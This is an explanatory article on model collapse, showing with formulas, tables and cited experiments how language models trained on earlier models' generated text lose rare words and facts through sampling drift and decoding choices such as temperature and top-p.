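# How language models trained on earlier models' text lose rare cases and overproduce common ones

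## How one language model's text becomes training data for the next

Model collapse is the degradation of language models when each one trains on text produced by earlier ones. Common wordings, facts and viewpoints become more common with each model, and rare ones tend to disappear. Each model also trains on the mistakes in its predecessor's text. Researchers named the effect in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT introduced generated text to the general public, and they still disagree about how much of it to expect outside the laboratory.

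### Probabilities, training and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these (the bar means "given"):

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the model assigns as high a probability as possible to a large body of text, the corpus. If "a cup of" occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed 60 times by "tea", 35 times by "coffee", 4 times by "cocoa" and once by "mate", the best fit gives those continuations 60%, 35%, 4% and 1%. A real model cannot keep a separate tally for every context, so it generalises across similar ones. Its probabilities are close to the corpus frequencies, and it leaves a little probability for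 continuations the corpus never contained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this stage as density estimation, the statistical term for learning a probability distribution from examples. Training aims to make the model's output resemble the corpus, and they show that such a model would produce some errors even if the corpus had none.

After a model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens, a separate step called decoding uses them to choose the text. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gave it. Sampling with temperature t first raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one, so a t below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the most likely tokens until their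 probabilities add up to at least p, then samples only from those. Beam search extends several candidate passages at once, keeps a fixed number of the most probable at each step, and returns the most probable one at the end.

| Token after "a cup of" | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 74.3% | 63.2% |
| coffee | 35% | 25.3% | 36.8% |
| cocoa | 4% | 0.33% | 0% |
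| mate | 1% | 0.02% | 0% |

Beam search has no column because it does not sample at random. Here it would write "tea", unless another word led to a more probable sequence overall.

The usual yardstick for how well a model predicts a text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues used the measure to compare decoding rules on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Beam search produced text that was far too predictable, at 1.48, and 29% of its passages repeated a phrase over and over. Plain sampling produced text that was too unpredictable, at 22.73, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each had slightly too much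 probability, and eventually one was drawn that made the rest of the passage incoherent. A temperature of 0.9 gave 10.25, and top-p at 0.95 gave 13.13.

So developers have a decent reason to trim improbable tokens, but doing so makes the text less varied. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) tried a range of decoding settings and found that every change that made the text more novel also made it worse, using perplexity as a proxy for quality. The models they tested are weak by present standards and the exact figures are dated, but anyone who generates text still has to choose a decoding setting.

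### The tail

A distribution's tail is the set of its many low-probability outcomes. For example, in the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" alone makes up nearly 7% of the text. Roughly half of the corpus's approximately 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once. Each of those 25,000 words makes up about one millionth of the text, but together they make up about 2.5%, more than a third as much as "the".

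The number of words that occur only once also gives a rough idea of how many are missing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applies an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, to facts in training data. The rule estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items seen once by the size of the sample. By this estimate, about 2.5% of the words in further text of the same kind as the Brown Corpus would be new to the corpus.

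A larger share of phrases than of words are rare, because words can combine in many ways. McCoy and colleagues compared Wikipedia text with a separate training set of 103 million words, also from Wikipedia. They found that 6% of the two-word sequences and 31% of the three-word sequences in the text did not appear in the training set. When models trained on that set sampled from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, only 2–3% of their two-word sequences and 17–22% of their three-word sequences were new. The models produced a larger share of new sequences than the human writers did when the sequences were longer than six words, so the shortfall concerns short phrases.

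Models lose rare facts in much the same way. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question (Dante and Florence, for example). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, because people given the background text for a second set of questions did best on the rare ones. When the team deleted relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, its accuracy dropped on questions that many documents had covered.

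BLOOM is an old model, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still finds that models improve mostly on frequent facts and retain infrequent ones less reliably. Its examples of infrequent knowledge include rare entities, specialist expertise, languages with few resources, and historical or cultural facts that seldom appear online. A model's text probably under-represents such material even before a second model trains on it.

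### The loop and its regimes

One round of the loop, called a generation, goes like this:

1. A developer trains a model on a corpus, which at the start is all human text.
2. People and programs use the model to produce text.
3. Some of that generated text enters the next corpus.
4. A developer, perhaps a different one, trains the next model on that corpus, and the round starts again.

One language model's text can enter the next model's training data by accident or on purpose. It happens by accident when people post chatbot-written text on the web and companies scrape the web for training text, as *Communications of the ACM* describes. Developers also generate training text on purpose because the supply of unused data is shrinking, according to Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

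By either route, the text that reaches the next model is rarely an unfiltered sample of the earlier model's output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) lists the filters on public text: people choose which drafts to publish, and automated ranking, moderation and deduplication determine what stays visible. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist who helped name model collapse, told *Communications of the ACM* that it arises when there are several steps and each depends on the output of the last. Using generated data once, for instance to supplement a scarce set of medical images, is different.

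The outcome over many generations depends heavily on which earlier text each corpus includes. Suppose the original corpus is a million words of human text and each model adds a million words of its own.

Under replacement, each model after the first trains only on the million words generated by the model before it. Under accumulation, each new batch is added to all the earlier text, so the original million human words stay in the corpus, making up half of the second model's training text and a tenth of the tenth model's. A fixed mix adds newly written human text in each round, for example 200,000 human words to 800,000 generated ones. This new text can restore a rare phrase that the earlier corpora had lost or never contained, while the original million words can restore only phrases that already appear in them.

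One formula covers all of these. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the distribution of the next corpus as

pᵢ₊₁ = α·q + β·pᵢ + γ·p₀

where q is the newest model's distribution, pᵢ the previous corpus, p₀ the original human distribution, and the three weights sum to one. Replacement sets α to 1. The fixed mix above has α = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. Accumulation has γ = 0 and a β that grows each round: 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4.

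In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing earlier training data with model-generated text and accumulating both, and argued that accumulation is closer to real practice. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, a co-author, likewise told Communications of the ACM that scraped model text is added to human text and doesn't replace it. Accumulation does seem more realistic than pure replacement, but it is also an idealisation, because web pages vanish and developers discard much of what they crawl.

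### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the data that models generate "end up polluting the training set of the next generation". They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about the tail, from late collapse, in which it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. In the tea example, early collapse is when "mate" has disappeared and "cocoa" is becoming rarer while tea and coffee still appear about as often as they should, and late collapse is when every cup holds tea.

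The definition of collapse describes a process and sets no threshold, so whether a model counts as collapsed depends on what one measures. Other papers define the term differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for test error that grows without limit.

The same team first presented the idea in a May 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. The original version used the term "model dementia". After readers objected that this trivialised the illness, the team replaced it with "model collapse", which echoes mode collapse, a fault in which an older kind of image generator settles on a few outputs. *Nature* received the paper in October 2023, accepted it in May 2024 and published it online on 24 July 2024.

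According to the preprint's abstract, the "use" of generated content in training causes irreversible defects. The *Nature* abstract changes this to "indiscriminate use", which allows that text someone has checked or mixed with human writing might not cause them. The *Nature* version also describes late collapse as having "substantially reduced variance" rather than "very small variance", and lists three sources of error instead of two.

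Model collapse resembles an older problem in machine learning called catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task overwrites what it learned for an earlier one. Forgetting can happen even when the new data is good. In model collapse, each new model may learn its training data accurately, but that data already misrepresents the original human text. The remedies overlap somewhat, since replaying old examples is a standard treatment for forgetting and keeping the original human text is an obvious one for collapse.

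Model collapse can happen without anyone intending harm, because ordinary users who post chatbot text can supply the training material that causes it. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make a model misbehave, sometimes only when a hidden trigger appears. Xie and Hu cite such an attack, which led an image classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit.

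### Drift, sharpening and the build-up of errors

At least three processes can contribute to model collapse, and the causes listed in the *Nature* paper do not fully separate them. Shumailov and colleagues list finite sample size, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training procedures. They do not list decoding separately, even though they used beam search to generate the text for their language-model experiment.

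Drift is random change in how frequent an item is, caused only by drawing a finite sample. If "mate" has a 1% share, a batch of 100 cups may contain none, one or three, even though the sampling is not biased toward tea or any other drink. Riis treats this as the textual counterpart of genetic drift in a small population. The expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but under replacement, a form that gets zero draws is lost permanently. Drift is weaker when samples are larger.

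Sharpening is any step that systematically moves probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones. Decoding at a temperature of 0.5, for example, lowers the probability of "mate" from 1% to 0.02%, whether the model generates a hundred cups or a billion. Human choice can also sharpen. Riis groups such effects under the broader term "selection" because a filter that rewards correctness or novelty can also protect rare material.

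The build-up of errors adds material that the original text did not contain, whereas drift and sharpening only change the shares of what was already there. A model that has fitted its corpus imperfectly produces some sentences that no human source would have supplied, such as ones with a false date or a garbled phrase, and the next model cannot tell them from the rest of its corpus. Shumailov and colleagues saw both kinds of change in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Later generations produced more of the sequences that the first model rated as highly probable, along with a growing set that the first model would almost never have written.

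## Why finite samples lose rare cases

The easiest learner to analyse is one that copies frequencies perfectly. It counts how often each item, such as a word or phrase, occurs in its training text, then writes new text by drawing items independently at exactly those rates. It adds no new items, and it doesn't favour common ones because it uses plain sampling rather than a low temperature. Under replacement, where each learner trains only on the previous learner's text, a chain of these learners still loses most of its rare items, so the loss can occur without a flaw in any model.

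### One round of copying

Suppose an item makes up a share p of the training text and the learner writes a new corpus of M items. Each draw misses the item with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so the chance that all M of them miss it is

P(item missing) = (1 − p)ᴹ ≈ exp(−Mp)

The approximation holds when p is small. If the old and new corpora are the same size, Mp is the number of copies the item had in the old one. An item with one copy has a 37% chance of being absent from the new corpus. With five copies the chance is 0.7%, and with fifty it is negligible.

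A phrase that occurs once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round, whether the corpus holds a hundred items or a trillion. A model that matched the Brown Corpus's word frequencies exactly would still omit roughly 9,200 of the corpus's 25,000 single-occurrence words from the first million words it generated.

The loss is permanent, because the next learner sets p to zero for an item it never saw. Mathematicians call zero an absorbing state because the process can enter it but not leave. A share of 100% is also absorbing, because no alternative remains. Real language models leave a little probability for unseen text, but they spread it over an enormous number of candidates, and nothing in the new corpus distinguishes the candidates that appeared in earlier text from those that never did.

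### Ten rounds and a hundred

After the first round the counts start to wander, because each round starts from whatever number of copies the last one left. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the chance that an item with c copies at the start is still present after k generations:

P(present after k generations) = 1 − exp(−c × gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

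Items disappear from a corpus in the same way that surnames disappear from a village. Each copy of an item leaves a random number of copies in the next corpus, one on average, and the item survives as long as at least one of its original copies still has descendants. If gₙ is the probability that a single copy in the first corpus still has descendants in the nth, then g₂ = 0.632, g₃ = 0.469 and g₁₀ = 0.172. These values are exact if the number of copies of each item varies independently, which makes the corpus size vary slightly too. If every corpus has exactly M items, they are close lower bounds.

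| Copies in the original corpus | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.98% | 62% |

The number of generations it takes to lose an item grows roughly in proportion to its starting number of copies. An item's chance of survival first falls below 50% in the 2nd generation if it starts with one copy, in the 13th if it starts with five, and around the 140th if it starts with fifty.

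Phrases that survive become more common on average. A phrase that starts with one copy still has an average of one after ten generations, but 84% of such phrases have disappeared by then, so the remaining 16% must average about six copies each. After a hundred generations, fewer than 2% remain, with about fifty copies each. Of the 25,000 words that occur once in the Brown Corpus, a chain of perfect copiers would keep about 4,000 through ten generations, and those 4,000 would together occur about as often as all 25,000 did originally.

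### Whether common items gain

Drift does not, on average, increase the share of items that were common in the human text. People often describe model collapse as a movement toward whatever is most common, which could be read to mean that it does. For instance, Gilestro (2026) writes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that a lineage of models "drifts toward its own most common behaviour".

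Riis proves in the first part of his Theorem 1 that an item's expected share of the text stays the same in the next corpus. The number of copies in that corpus follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips, with mean Mp. Dividing by the corpus size, M, gives an expected share of p, the same as before. This holds whether an item's share is 60% or one in a million. It also holds for any group of items, so the original tail as a whole keeps its expected share of the text even as most of its members disappear.

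After one round of full replacement, an item's share varies around its expected value with variance p(1 − p)/M, where p is the item's previous share and M is the sample size. A common item can lose a few copies and remain in the data, but an item with only one or two copies can disappear.

Carried on for long enough, the process leaves a single item. As long as two or more items remain, their shares keep fluctuating, and with a finite corpus one of them sooner or later reaches 100%. The chance that a given item is the winner follows from the unchanged expectation. Suppose it starts with share q and takes over with probability Q. Its final share is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected final share is

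Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0 = Q

The expected share stays at q, so Q = q. Suresh and colleagues get the same answer by instead writing out the chance of moving from each count to every other count and solving for where the chain ends.

In the example of the drinks that follow "a cup of", tea ends up as the only drink in 60% of chains, coffee in 35%, cocoa in 4% and mate in 1%. Even tea, the most common drink, therefore disappears from 40% of chains. Each chain ends with only one drink, but the pooled final text of thousands of independent chains would contain all four in their original proportions.

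Gilestro's phrase is right in a weaker sense. The share of whichever item is in the lead tends to rise, since one item must eventually reach 100%. But luck partly decides which item that is, and it need not be the one people used most. If the same common items gain share in chain after chain, drift alone cannot explain it.

### The Wright–Fisher model

Biologists have studied this process since the early 1930s, when Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced it as a model of genetic drift. In their version the items are alleles, the alternative forms of a gene, and the corpus is a population's stock of gene copies. Each new population draws its genes at random from the last. If an allele has i copies out of M, the chance that it has j copies in the next generation is

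P(i → j) = [M! / (j! (M − j)!)] × (i/M)ʲ × (1 − i/M)ᴹ⁻ʲ

Setting j to zero gives the formula for a missing item again.

Geneticists also have a standard measure of diversity, H = 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two items picked at random from the population differ. It shrinks by the same factor every generation, on average:

Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/M)ᵗ

If we pick two items at random from the new corpus, allowing repeats, we pick the same position twice with probability 1/M, and the items are identical. Otherwise, they are two independent draws from the old distribution and differ with probability H. So each round multiplies H by 1 − 1/M. Gilestro's simulated results matched this formula to within 0.5%.

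For the four drinks, H starts at 0.52. It takes 69 generations to halve with 100 cups per round, and about 693,000 with a million items per round. H is a poor measure of losses in the tail, because rare items scarcely affect the chance that two random picks differ. After ten generations at a million items per round, H has fallen by only 0.001%, but 84% of the items that began with a single copy are gone.

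Two very different timescales also appear in formulas that Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta derived in the 1960s, which Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, restate. Among the runs in which an item with initial share p eventually disappears, the average wait is

t = −2M × p/(1 − p) × ln p

A single copy in a million lasts about 28 generations on average before it is lost. The typical time is only around two generations, but a few long-lived exceptions raise the average. In the rare run where a single copy displaces everything else, doing so takes about 2M generations, or two million. A large corpus can therefore lose most of its rarest material within a few dozen generations and still be far from late collapse.

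### Earlier work on language and learning

In *Words as alleles* (2010), Reali and Griffiths modeled a chain of language learners. Each learner hears a limited sample of the previous learner's speech, infers how often to use each word by Bayes' rule, and then speaks at those rates. They showed that the chain behaves like a Wright–Fisher population. The model can reproduce the S-shaped curve along which new forms often spread, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between how common a word is and how likely it is to die out.

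Learners' prior expectations affect whether variants survive. Blythe (2011) explains in *Neutral Evolution* that a learner who assumes any variant might occur acts like a source of mutation, which lets several variants coexist indefinitely. Without mutation, every variant but one eventually disappears. Blythe finds that this holds for a wide family of models, including ones with many speakers who influence each other unequally and ones with different rules for which utterances a speaker remembers.

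Blythe mainly proposes treating drift as a null model, a calculation of what chance alone would produce. A linguist who wants to credit a change to prestige or ease of pronunciation should first check whether drift would have produced it anyway. The same check is useful for model collapse, because phrases can be lost by chance even when models have no bias toward bland text.

Crutchfield and Whalen came closest to this problem. In their chains, each learner infers a statistical model from a sample that its "teacher" generated, then uses that model to generate a new sample for its "student". They compared this to the children's game of Telephone. The process is essentially the replacement loop, and they described it eleven years before anyone called the result model collapse.

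They also kept track of the order of symbols, which the basic genetic model ignores, and this changes where the process can stop. A strictly alternating sequence, 010101, reproduces itself perfectly, so both symbols keep a 50% share forever even though no variation is left for drift to act on. Riis finds the same kind of end state in models that predict each word from the few before it. Text can therefore collapse completely into a fixed loop of words, where each context has exactly one continuation, as well as into a single word repeated endlessly.

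These results all rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet. *Drift, finite populations, and language change* lists them for the human case: variants mix at random, no variant has an advantage in copying, no new variants arise, and none arrive from outside. In the training loop, sharpening gives some outputs an advantage, a model's errors introduce new variants, and fresh human text brings in variants from outside.

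### Predicting the first loss

It would be useful to know how many rounds a chain can run before it loses anything at all. Population genetics already had an exact formula for the average, but it required a sum over every possible subset of items. With 30 items that is about a billion terms, and each further item doubles the work. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, replaced it with a product that has one factor per item:

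P(no item lost by generation t) = Π [1 − exp(−2Mpᵢ/t)]

They derive this result by treating each item's share as an independent random walk, although the shares are not strictly independent because they must add up to 100%. They prove that this still gives the same average waiting time as the older formula. Each factor also agrees closely with the survival formula of Suresh and colleagues, because gₖ approaches 2/k as k grows.

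For fixed starting shares, the average time until the first item is lost is proportional to the sample size M. In one simulation, Benati and colleagues used 100 items of unequal frequency and a million draws per generation. Over 1,000 runs, the first item disappeared after an average of 45.6 generations, compared with a predicted 46.4. The predictions are slightly too high when there are only three or four items or when samples are very small.

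They then tested the prediction on a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. The network learned to predict sequences of 30 symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before. It trained first on the true sequences, then on 100,000 samples of its own predictions per round, until one symbol had disappeared for good. Across 100 repetitions, this took about 311 retrainings on average, and the distribution of waiting times closely followed the predicted curve. Runs with 20,000 and 50,000 samples per round also matched the prediction.

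The rarest symbols determine how soon the first loss occurs. If all 30 symbols had been equally common, the first loss would come at about 3,640 rounds under the same law, nearly twelve times as late.

Benati and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, sampling noise governs the first loss regardless of the network's design. Their experiment supports this for an easy task, because with only 30 symbols and so many samples, even a small network can learn the frequencies almost perfectly and come close to the ideal copier the theory assumes. As they acknowledge, the experiment is weaker evidence about large language models, and Gilestro's results suggest that design does matter once the task is harder. His two sequence-generating networks lost items more slowly than drift predicts because they assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, which also kept spurious items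 in circulation. An image generator trained on its own handwritten digits lost variety faster than drift predicts. It concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro suggests treating a real model as Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias, which seems a fair way to use the theory.

### Whether drift is too slow to matter

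The most obvious objection is that modern corpora are huge. Suresh and colleagues themselves say that if language models estimate frequencies about as well as possible, they may take a very large number of rounds to forget relatively frequent words and phrases. To check their theory on text, they trained simple word-sequence models on a Wikipedia corpus and regenerated a million tokens each round, and the number of surviving words stayed close to what their formula predicts. By that formula, a word with a million copies would take almost three million generations to fall to a 50% chance of survival, which is more successive models than any developer will ever train.

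A large corpus keeps common words from being lost in sampling, but it protects rare items much less, because an item's survival depends on how many times it appears, not on the size of the corpus. Adding text helps a rare item if the item then appears more often. But the added text also brings in new items that appear only once, and these are as likely to be lost as the earlier ones were.

Sample size is a larger problem for words in context. A language model mostly needs to learn what follows a particular run of words, and its only examples are the places where those words occur. If "a cup of" occurs 100 times in a corpus of a billion words, the model has 100 examples of what comes next. If just one of them is "mate", there is a 37% chance that "a cup of mate" will be missing from the next round of text, regardless of how large the rest of the corpus is.

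Human learners face the same difficulty. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) point out that people hear fewer examples of uncommon words, so the mix of alternative forms they hear for each one varies more by chance. They suggest this could help explain why uncommon words become regular faster than common ones.

Riis measured the difference between words and contexts in English prose. He fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. He then used the model to generate a replacement corpus of the same size, fitted a new model to that corpus, and continued for twelve generations. He did the same with texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin.

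| Source | Words of text | Distinct words left after 12 generations | Distinct three-word sequences left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 4,013,000 | 47% | 21% |
| Austen | 601,000 | 45% | 17% |
| Darwin | 356,000 | 41% | 17% |

A three-word sequence survives only if all three words survive and the model also happens to write them in that order again. Far more sequences are possible than the available text can contain. Doyle used about 55,000 distinct words, which could form some 166 trillion three-word sequences (most of them nonsense), but his collected fiction is only long enough to contain four million. Doyle's text is eleven times as long as Darwin's, yet the share of sequences that survived was only slightly higher, at 21% compared with 17%. This comparison is rough because the two men wrote such different prose.

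Replacing only half of the corpus in each round slowed the loss considerably. At that rate, Doyle's text kept 84% of its words and 68% of its three-word sequences over the twelve generations. In Riis's theory, though, replacing only part of a fixed-size corpus just delays the loss. A word with k copies out of M still eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, whatever fraction of the text is replaced each round.

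These runs probably overstate the danger to a modern language model. Four million words is a tiny corpus by current standards, and a trigram model treats every pair of preceding words as a separate case. A neural network generalises across similar contexts, so losing one particular sequence may not harm it. Generalisation helps much less with arbitrary facts. A model can infer that "a cup of cocoa" is plausible from other text about mugs and hot drinks, but if the only sentence giving a minor poet's birthplace drops out of the corpus, the model can't recover it from the remaining text. The reply to the objection is therefore stronger for isolated facts than for turns of phrase, and nobody has yet shown how scarce the relevant contexts are in a corpus of trillions of words.

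Losing rare items is sometimes an improvement. In a small trial with Austen's novels, Riis inserted variant spellings at a rate of 0.5% and ran the same loop. The variants became rarer and the standard spellings more common. But rare words that Austen had spelled correctly also disappeared, because a perfect copier cannot distinguish a misprint from an unusual word.

Riis's proof that expected shares stay the same covers only single words drawn independently, and the trigram runs also show that the result does not extend to longer contexts. When his model reaches a pair of words that no longer occurs in the corpus, it backs off, meaning that it predicts from the last word alone. Suppose the text once contained "a gourd of mate" and the pair "gourd of" has since disappeared. If the model produces that pair by another route, it predicts the next word from "of" alone, and "the" is far more likely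 than "mate". Each lost context sends the model to a shorter one that many other phrases share, so common continuations start to gain at the expense of rare ones even though every draw is fair.

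## Why common outputs gain share beyond chance

Decoding settings that sharpen the model's distribution can raise the share of common continuations at every token, whereas back-off raises it only where a context has vanished from the corpus. The next model then learns this larger share as if people had written that way. If developers keep the same settings, decoding favors common continuations again in every generation.

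### How temperature compounds

Take a chain under replacement in which every model fits its training text perfectly and samples at temperature T. The first model learns an item's human probability, p, and writes the item with probability proportional to p^(1/T). The second model learns the new probability and raises it to the power 1/T again. Rescaling divides every item by the same number, so it leaves their proportions alone. After k generations,

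share ∝ p^((1/T)^k)

Suppose people phrase something one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, odds of 9 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 raises the odds to the power 1/0.9 in each generation. After five generations the combined exponent is (1/0.9)^5 = 1.69, so the odds become 9^1.69, or about 41 to 1, and the minority wording falls to 2.4%. After ten generations the exponent is 2.87, the odds are about 545 to 1, and the minority wording falls to 0.2%. Ten generations at 0.9 have the same effect as a single generation at 0.35.

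| Temperature | Minority share after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 0.0002% | practically 0% |

A temperature of 0.9 is a mild setting, and few readers of the first model's text would notice that a wording fell from 10% to 8%. The loss becomes a problem when each later model is trained on the previous model's text and sampled at the same temperature, because the wording becomes rarer each time.

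Generating more text reduces drift but not the effect of sharpening. If each corpus contains a million instances of this choice, drift alone would typically move the 10% wording's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point over five generations. Sharpening at temperature 0.9 would lower it by 7.6 points over the same five generations, even with a trillion instances.

Common items can lose share too. Among the four drinks that follow "a cup of", one generation at temperature 0.9 raises tea from 60% to 62.1% and lowers coffee from 35% to 34.1%. By the tenth generation, tea has 82%, coffee 18%, and cocoa 0.03%. When the temperature is only slightly below 1, an item gains share only if its probability is above one divided by the perplexity of the choice. The perplexity here is 2.3, so the threshold is about 43%, and only tea is above it.

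Temperature acts on each context separately, so a word that is rare overall can still become more common where it is the most likely choice. "Mate", for example, becomes more common after "a gourd of" even as it becomes rarer after "a cup of". Unusual combinations of words disappear well before the unusual words in them, because the effect multiplies along a passage. If a sentence takes a 10% option at three independent points, five generations at temperature 0.9 make each option about four times rarer and the whole sentence about 75 times rarer.

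A developer could flatten the distribution again by sampling at a temperature above 1, but in a finite corpus this can restore the share only of items that are still present. Suppose the original corpus has 1,000 cups, ten of them mate. Under drift alone, mate would have about a 96% chance of lasting five generations. Five generations at a temperature of 0.9 reduce its expected count to less than one cup, so it will probably disappear by chance, and raising the temperature later can't bring it back.

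### Cutting the tail

Top-p sampling can remove an item in one step, as it does with cocoa and mate at p = 0.9. A successor model fitted perfectly to the resulting text would give both zero probability.

Whether later rounds remove more options depends on how finely the probability is divided among them. After the first round, tea has 63.2% and coffee 36.8%. A second round at 0.9 has to keep both to reach the threshold, so nothing more disappears. In a context with thousands of small options, each round removes the rarest ones, which together hold roughly a tenth of the remaining probability. After ten rounds, the surviving options are ones that made up only about 35% of the original text. The trimming stops once every surviving option has more than a 10% share, so no context can end up with more than nine continuations. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens,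 makes its whole cut in the first round if the next model fits perfectly.

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a missing tail harms the next model. They assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, a common approximation for words, in which the i-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to 1/iˢ. Each item could be a fact or a skill. Their simplest learner only memorises. It answers correctly about any item in its training data and fails on all others, so its error rate is the total real-world frequency of the items it has never seen.

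If such a learner trains on N examples of human data, its error falls in proportion to N^(−(s−1)/s) for as long as the data lasts. With s = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data. If it trains on generated data that contains only the K most common items, then

error ≈ N^(−(s−1)/s) + K^(−(s−1))

up to constant factors. More data shrinks the first term and does nothing to the second. With s = 1.5 and K = 1,000, the missing items make up 2.4% of the real distribution, so the error levels off at 2.4% after some tens of thousands of examples. Halving that floor would take a generator that covers 4,000 items.

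A finite training set also leaves out rare cases, though a larger one includes more of them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, regardless of the size of the training set.

Temperature narrows a Zipf tail without ending it. It changes the exponent from s to s/T, so 1.5 becomes 1.67 after one generation at 0.9 and 2.54 after five. The learner keeps improving, but each halving of its error now takes about ten times as much data after one generation and 34 times as much after five. (Dohmatob and colleagues print the condition for this slowdown as a smaller exponent, but their own formula gives a slower decline only for a larger one.)

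One experiment tested this idea on a small transformer that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Larger divisors are naturally rarer: 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, 15% have 2, and only 0.6% have 10. The transformer learns new divisors in bursts. When trained only on another model's answers, it failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned.

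They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text. The model then completed the passages, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9, and its completions became the training data for the next round. The first generated dataset was still somewhat useful, but the second was much less so. This fits the theory, but every round used the same decoding settings, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from decoding rather than from finite samples or imperfect fitting.

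### Picking the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding, which always takes the single most probable token, is the limit of lowering the temperature to zero. Beam search searches for the most probable passage as a whole. With beam search, a model given the same prompt a thousand times returns the same completion every time, so the next training corpus contains none of the alternatives.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this effect with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. The most accurate classifier therefore labels every new picture "nurse". If the dataset doubles in size by adding pictures labelled by this classifier, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the share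 at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the classifier that always answers "nurse". So a developer who judges models by accuracy on individual cases will tend to choose the one that distorts the data.

They call a learning method uniformly faithful if its output is about as biased as its training data. Say the output exceeds the training data's bias by at most δ, and each round adds m human examples and k generated ones to everything already collected. They prove that the model's bias relative to the human data never exceeds

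δ × (m + k)/m

If the corpus settles at a bias B, new material must have the same average bias. Human text has zero bias and generated text has bias B + δ, so B = k(B + δ)/(m + k), which gives B = kδ/m. The model adds another δ, making its total bias kδ/m + δ. When 80% of new material is generated, this total is 5δ. The bias therefore stays small indefinitely if δ is small, but it can come to dominate the dataset if δ is large.

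Their experiments support this. In one, half of the training images showed dogs, and an image classifier labelled 80% of the new images in each round. Its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. That classifier picked the most likely label, but heavily trained classifiers that are unsure often still reproduce the label proportions of their training data. A second classifier described people and activities in photographs. For activities where 70% of the labels were female, it predicted "female" 90% of the time at first and 97% after 16 rounds. For activities with a male majority, the male share also rose quickly. The predictions for each activity moved toward that activity's majority, as the temperature formula would suggest for separate contexts.

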